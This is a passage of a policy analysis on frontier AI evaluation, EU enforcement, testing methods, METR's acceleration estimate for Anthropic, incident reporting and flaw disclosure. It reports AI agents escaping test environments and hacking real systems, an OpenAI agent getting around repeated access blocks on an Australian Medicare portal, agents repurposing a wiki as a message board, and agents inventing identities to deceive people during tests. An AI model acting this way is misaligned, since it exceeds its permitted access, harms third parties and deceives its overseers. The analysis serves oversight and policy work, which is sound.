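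The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money and largely avoid the conflict of interest that affects private auditors. They are less protected from political pressure, because they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor could still disagree with the NSA in writing, and Congress could ask to see the disagreement. The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable because the contracts already exist. With only 30 days for a review, the assessor would probably have to work alongside the NSA's testers instead of waiting for their results.

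The other proposal is for NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant would have something specific to challenge. The government could do this without disclosing any of the names it withheld in October. It would also cost very little, which makes it the easier of the two proposals to defend.

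### Europe: a regulator that can demand access

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Illinois's audit law. Any developer that offers such a model in the EU, even one based elsewhere, must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

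The AI Office can begin by requesting documents. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Office has a legal right to request access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including its source code.

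If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine developers, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

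A developer can launch a model without waiting for the AI Office to test or approve it. The Office may also be slow, because it has to consult national governments' representatives before an evaluation and give the developer time to respond. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, and an evaluation could easily take longer than that. Stein and colleagues estimate that the Office could need hundreds of technical staff to use its powers.

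### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have to show this in some other way.

The Code's safety chapter requires developers to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The regulator added manipulation, which most developers had left out of their own safety frameworks.

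Each developer must give the AI Office a report on its model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains how the developer tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer publishes a summary if others need it to assess or reduce the risk. Europe's system is therefore also fairly closed, although its rules are public.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators alongside the developer's own testers. It treats 20 business days as a sign of adequate time for most evaluations, whereas some evaluators told Axios they were getting only a few days. After release, the developer should give suitable outsiders free access for research and not retaliate against them for publishing their findings.

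A developer can skip the outside evaluation before release if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable for a new field, but there are so few specialists that developers could rely on it often. The AI Office could limit this by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and asking developers why they had not approached them.

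### The reported investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first major test of these powers may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web had cited a Euronews report that the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models. These accounts come from press reports, and an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

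The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and expects developers to manage systemic risks from then on. The companies' victims were also real organisations, not part of a test. If the lawyers' argument succeeded, Europe's regulator would have strong powers over models on the market but little control over the period before release, when some of the worst incidents have occurred.

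AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model without settling whether the law covers it, but only if the developer lets them. A regulator could use voluntary access for routine tests and save its legal powers for a refusal or a serious incident. Developers might then become more careful about what they volunteer, since a bad result could lead to a fine.

### Whether government testers agree with each other

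National institutes have been comparing methods since November 2024, when they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. It runs joint tests and publishes guidance on methods, but it has no authority over developers and cannot approve a model.

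The first joint test was a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. Singapore led the second, in 2025, which covered two downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to check whether the models would help with crimes or breach privacy or copyright, and whether their safeguards could be bypassed.

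Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The institutes had both people and a language model grade the answers, and agreement between the two varied by language and type of harm. The testers recommended clearer instructions for human graders and translations that fit the local culture. Two governments could therefore run the same test on the same model and report different safety levels if one used human graders and the other used a language model.

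A third exercise covered AI agents, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain on cybersecurity. The participants focused on problems with the test methods rather than on ranking the models. That was the right priority, because tests of agents can differ in more ways, such as the tools testers provide and the number of steps they allow.

Some disagreement between institutes is also due to chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks, and two institutes each run all 20 once. Even with identical methods, their scores will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 27% of the time. With 200 such tasks, a gap that large would almost never happen by chance. Expensive cyber exercises often have few tasks, so institutes need to repeat them before treating a difference as real.

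If governments agreed on methods, they could rely on each other's results and save scarce staff for tests that nobody has done. But they can compare methods only for tests they can share. The American cyber benchmark is classified, so most of the network cannot check it. If a British result differed from the NSA's, other members would have no way to find out why.

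## Turning a finding into a decision

Two institutes that agree on a test result can still disagree about what anyone should do about it. If the parties leave that question until the result arrives, they will probably have to answer it shortly before a launch, when the drawbacks of a delay are more obvious than a danger that is only probable.

### What to agree before the test

The developer and the evaluator first need to agree on who will receive the result and how soon. SecureBio's preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI more than two weeks before the release, which left time to change the model. If the findings had arrived a day before launch, they might have led only to an extra paragraph in the system card. If the result goes only to the safety team, the board depends on that team to pass it on.

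Each possible result then needs an action. A rule that covers only release can miss continued development. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time. But the company was not slowing development broadly, so a rule about release would have had little effect on its work.

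Some actions, such as a fixed waiting period, don't depend on a finding. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait gives evaluators time and leaves less to argue about. But it lasts just as long for a harmless model as for an alarming one, so it can't replace a rule based on evaluation results.

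Someone usually has the power to override the rule. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. An override is easier to defend if the rule names who can use it and requires that person to send written reasons to the board or a regulator.

Many results are unclear, so the last thing to settle is who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI paused some of its work in August because its staff could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. If OpenAI's rule had required proof of that capability, the same evidence might not have led to a pause.

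### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it, and a test fails 80% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, of which 40 fail and 10 pass. Of the 950 safe models, 855 pass and 95 fail. So about 1.2% of the models that pass are dangerous (10 of 865), compared with about 30% of those that fail (40 of 135).

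Suppose also that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, and that a delay long enough to fix it would cost $1 billion. The developer would bear the whole cost of the delay but only 5% of the harm, because most of the victims are other people.

| Illustration | Chance of danger | Expected harm to society | Expected harm to the developer | Best for society | Best for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
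| No test | 5% | $500 million | $25 million | Release | Release |
| Pass | 1.2% | $116 million | $6 million | Release | Release |
| Fail | 30% | $2.96 billion | $148 million | Delay | Release |

If the model fails the test, society should delay its release, because the expected harm of $2.96 billion is more than the $1 billion cost of the delay. But the developer would release the model even if it were certain that the model was dangerous, because its share of the harm would be $500 million, half the cost of the delay. So no test, however accurate, could change the developer's decision.

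For society, the test is worth about $265 million per model. Without it, society would release every model, at an expected cost of $500 million each. With it, the expected cost falls to $235 million, made up of $100 million in harm from dangerous models that pass and $135 million from delays. The whole saving comes from holding back models that fail, and the test is worth nothing if the developer alone decides whether to release.

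A law could change the developer's calculation by making the developer pay for about 34% of the harm, or by fining it at least $852 million for releasing a model that failed. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, such as a developer breaking its own safety framework, is $1 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would reach $852 million only for a company with annual turnover of about $28 billion or more.

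Real developers are less indifferent than this one. They have reputations and worried employees, and OpenAI paused work on Astra though no law required it to. But some of what a developer loses in a delay goes to its competitors, so society may lose less than the company does, which would widen the gap between them.

### Separating the probability from the decision

In the illustration, the evaluator's job is to estimate how far a test result should change the probability that the model is dangerous. A fail multiplies the odds of danger by 8 (80% divided by 10%), and a pass divides them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). The evaluator can defend those numbers with evidence about the test, but it has no special authority on how much harm is worth risking to avoid a $1 billion delay, because that depends on who would suffer the harm and who would benefit from the model. Someone who answers to the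 public should make that choice and set the threshold that follows from it. Here, society should delay whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, which is the cost of delay divided by the harm.

Two people can trust the same test and still disagree about what to do, because they started with different estimates of the danger. With these costs, the result changes the decision only for someone who initially puts the chance of danger between about 1.4% and 33%. Anyone below that range would release even after a fail, and anyone above it would delay even after a pass. The decision also depends on the size of the harm. If a dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of harm, society should delay whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%, so the 1.2% that remains after a pass is far too high. A pass would justify release only if the test caught more than 98% of dangerous models.

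If an evaluator reports only that a risk is "acceptable", readers can't tell how much of that conclusion came from the test and how much from the evaluator's own view of how bad the consequences would be. An evaluator who wants a particular outcome can also skew the probability estimate to get it. Testing can't be fully separated from such judgments, though. Whoever designs a test has to choose between missing more dangerous models and wrongly failing more safe ones, so the decision-maker should say beforehand which mistake is worse. Evaluators also seldom know their tests' error rates, because they have few models that everyone agrees are dangerous. Planting known faults, as governments could do to check private verifiers, would give a rough estimate of those rates.

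### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, an outside evaluator supplied an estimate and a developer made the decision. The risk was that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for this risk in Anthropic's policy. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two, and AI's contribution to research, as opposed to more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

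METR's access was unusually good. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October and interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a passage listing what METR could see, including test scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model.

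METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

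Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers' work by much more than two times. Developers also make progress by using more computing power each year, so doubling the total means finding improvements to algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because improvements get harder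 to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment, and calls this figure very uncertain.

Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, leaving the public with the probability and the weaker part of the evidence for it. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause, which is one of the threshold's two conditions. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of what might slow the acceleration is also missing.

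### What the August report left out

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published three months earlier, in August. The public version said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

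Anthropic did admit some doubt in the public report, saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The private report also said its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

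"Less than a factor of 2" was probably true, but it misled readers about how close the company was to the threshold. A rule for reporting thresholds should require the estimate and its range, since a yes or no doesn't distinguish 1.2 from 1.97. The rule should also specify what evidence counts. METR (2026) had objected in May that Anthropic's February report relied on a survey of how staff used its models, which provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

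The threshold doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. By METR's index, a rule that applied as soon as the company could not rule out that progress had doubled would have applied by November. A rule that required 95% confidence that progress had at least doubled would not have applied, because the interval starts at 1.5. Both rules use the same number and differ only in who bears the burden of proof.

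### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The timing does not show that METR's assessment caused the statement, because Anthropic had already written on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it did not mention METR in its stated reason.

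Zinner points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not think the model has met the threshold, but that this is uncertain. The two documents are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the other document is about where the company's research is going.

A good argument for acting on expectations is that benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores will always decide late. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and the material METR could not publish includes the forecasts for future models. The filing does not give a date, an expected speed or any model names.

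Anthropic disclosed one of its most important safety findings to investors in a document that carries liability for misleading statements under the law that protects shareholders. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy also leaves Anthropic a lot of freedom to decide what happens next. It describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems, and do more research on security and alignment. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them alone. In the filing, the company says it is still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

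On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real setback for a company in a race, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If the policy had named an action in advance, outsiders could at least have judged whether it was large enough before the company had to take it.

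### The Medicare breach

Anthropic's finding concerned a future risk. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the agent reportedly got around repeated access blocks. Australian officials said it opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. They were not aware of it reaching any personal Medicare information.

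*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and both judgements seem fair. For about three months, the people responsible for the portal could not look for files the agent had left, close the gap it had used or check whether anyone else had used it.

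When a developer stays silent about an incident for a long time, it may not have noticed, or it may have noticed and told no one. The public record on the Medicare breach does not show which happened. Both have happened at OpenAI. In the Hugging Face case, iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. Better monitoring would help developers notice incidents, but they also need a duty to report the ones they find.

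### Why the reporting rules fit this case badly

The first reporting laws for frontier AI concentrate on catastrophes, and the Medicare breach was not one.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Who hears | Does it fit the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Mainly deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State emergency services office | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |
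| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, duties in force since August 2025 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Possibly, if the breach counts as serious |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents linked to catastrophic risk | 72 hours | State authorities | Not in force at the time |

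Illinois's law also requires reports of serious incidents. Under these laws, reports go to the developer's regulator, not to the organisation the model broke into. Even a prompt report to Brussels or Sacramento would not have reached anyone in Canberra. In June, the Commission also could not yet enforce the EU's duty with fines, because its enforcement powers began only in August.

Australia's own privacy law would probably not have helped. It requires an organisation that holds personal information to report breaches likely to cause serious harm, but an agency can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

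A better rule would require a developer to notify the affected organisation within a few days, with a copy to the regulator, whenever the developer's model gets into a system without permission, even if no one is hurt. The deadline should run from when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed, because a deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a reason not to look. The duty should also cover evaluators. Moody describes an incident during AISI's own cyber tests in which agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. AISI published a report on the incident, but the California law applies only to developers.

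Developers would likely have to report many trivial events at first, and they will object to this. Aviation handles a similar problem by separating accidents, which operators must report immediately, from near misses. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If they do so within 10 days, the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. A similar system for AI could collect reports of minor incidents from every developer and publish the patterns without names.

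Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems of this general kind because even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. They also say existing regulators could handle many of the problems such a system reveals, so it need not wait for a new AI agency. California has made a start by requiring its emergency services office to let the public report critical incidents and, from 2027, to publish an anonymised summary every year. But the narrow definition of an incident will keep most near misses out of that summary.

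### Reporting a flaw that several developers share

Outsiders often find a problem before it causes an incident. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. This is called coordinated disclosure. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all their makers at once, so that none of them learns about it from an attacker.

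Researchers have used the same method for AI. In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind found that ChatGPT sometimes output its training data, including personal details, when asked to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later. That worked because one company was clearly responsible for the flaw. If a trick gets past the safeguards of five companies' models, all five need to be warned, along with thousands of businesses that have built products on those models, and no established body passes the warning on to all of them.

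Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written with specialists in software security, law and policy. It has three parts:

1. Researchers would use a standard report form that identifies the system and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw and describes its likely effects. They would also follow rules of engagement, such as not harming real users.
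2. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and would promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules.
3. A coordination centre would send each report to every developer and other organisation that the flaw might affect.

The third part fills the largest gap, since a single company can do the first two but has little reason to warn its competitors. It also creates the greatest danger, because a central collection of working attacks on every major model would be very valuable to criminals. The centre would need strong security and would have to share some details with only a few people. AI flaws are also harder to fix than ordinary bugs. A developer may block one wording of a harmful request but miss many others, so publishing after 90 days could help attackers even if the company has done its best.

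Legal protection matters because testing can break a company's terms of service or computer-misuse laws. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it is unclear how far it covers research on problems such as bias. The safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024 would address both company lawsuits and account closures.

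A safe harbour can make protection depend on what people do rather than who they are, so that anyone who sells an attack or uses it on real victims loses the protection. This addresses the usual objection that criminals will claim to be researchers. Companies could still refuse to let strangers test whether their systems will help with biological weapons, and reserve those tests for evaluators they have vetted.

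A developer's promise also can't bind anyone else. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, asks people to report weaknesses as soon as possible, but its *Report a cyber security system risk* page says the policy does not allow them to test its systems. A researcher who tested whether an AI agent would break into a real government portal could break the rules even with OpenAI's full permission. Such tests need copies of the systems or consent from the systems' owners.

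### Who has to prove what

Some people who want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Under evaluation regimes, developers may continue until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. The evaluator is often a non-profit or public agency that works for free, on terms the developer sets. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, and experts still disagree widely about how likely that is. Because of that disagreement, these critics argue, developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue.

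The critics add that the public takes a pass as reassurance, even though evaluators can't establish safety, as several evaluators admit. They also argue that evaluations achieve little without a law that attaches consequences to the results, and that they draw money and talented people away from campaigning for such a law.

The illustration shows why this position is coherent. Someone who puts the chance of danger above a third would delay release whatever the test result. Someone who estimates the harm in trillions of dollars would also delay, unless the test were far more accurate than any that evaluators can offer now. For both of them, a pass can only do harm, because it may persuade other people to go ahead with the release.

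Defenders of evaluations reply that evaluators did not place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. In most countries a new product is legal until lawmakers restrict it, so that burden exists whether or not anyone runs tests. Lawmakers also find it easier to require something that already exists. METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted responsible scaling policies in 2023. Companies adopted versions of them, and California, New York and the EU then drew on the companies' frameworks. Illinois has since made outside audits compulsory, so the complaint that no law requires independent checks is much weaker now than it was before July 2026.

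This is decent evidence that evaluators' work helped to produce binding rules, but those rules have hardly shifted the burden of proof. California requires developers to publish reports but not to get permission. The EU lets developers launch without approval, and the American order of June rules out compulsory licences. Nobody can know whether the same money and people would have won a stricter law by campaigning for one.

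METR's November assessment does not fit well with the claim that evaluations mainly reassure people. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the evidence that METR could not publish. An evaluator with good access and the right to publish its conclusions can alarm people as well as calm them, depending on what it finds and what it is allowed to say.

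American drug law moved the burden of proof to companies in stages. From 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe. The company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, and the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the agency's approval before selling a new drug and to prove that it worked.

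A legislature could start with the 1938 version for frontier models. The developer would file its evidence, including any outside evaluations, and a regulator would have a fixed time to object. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks the research itself is too dangerous, since a model can do harm before its developer files anything. But a failed test would have a consequence, and a regulator could hold back a model because the evidence was too weak, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.
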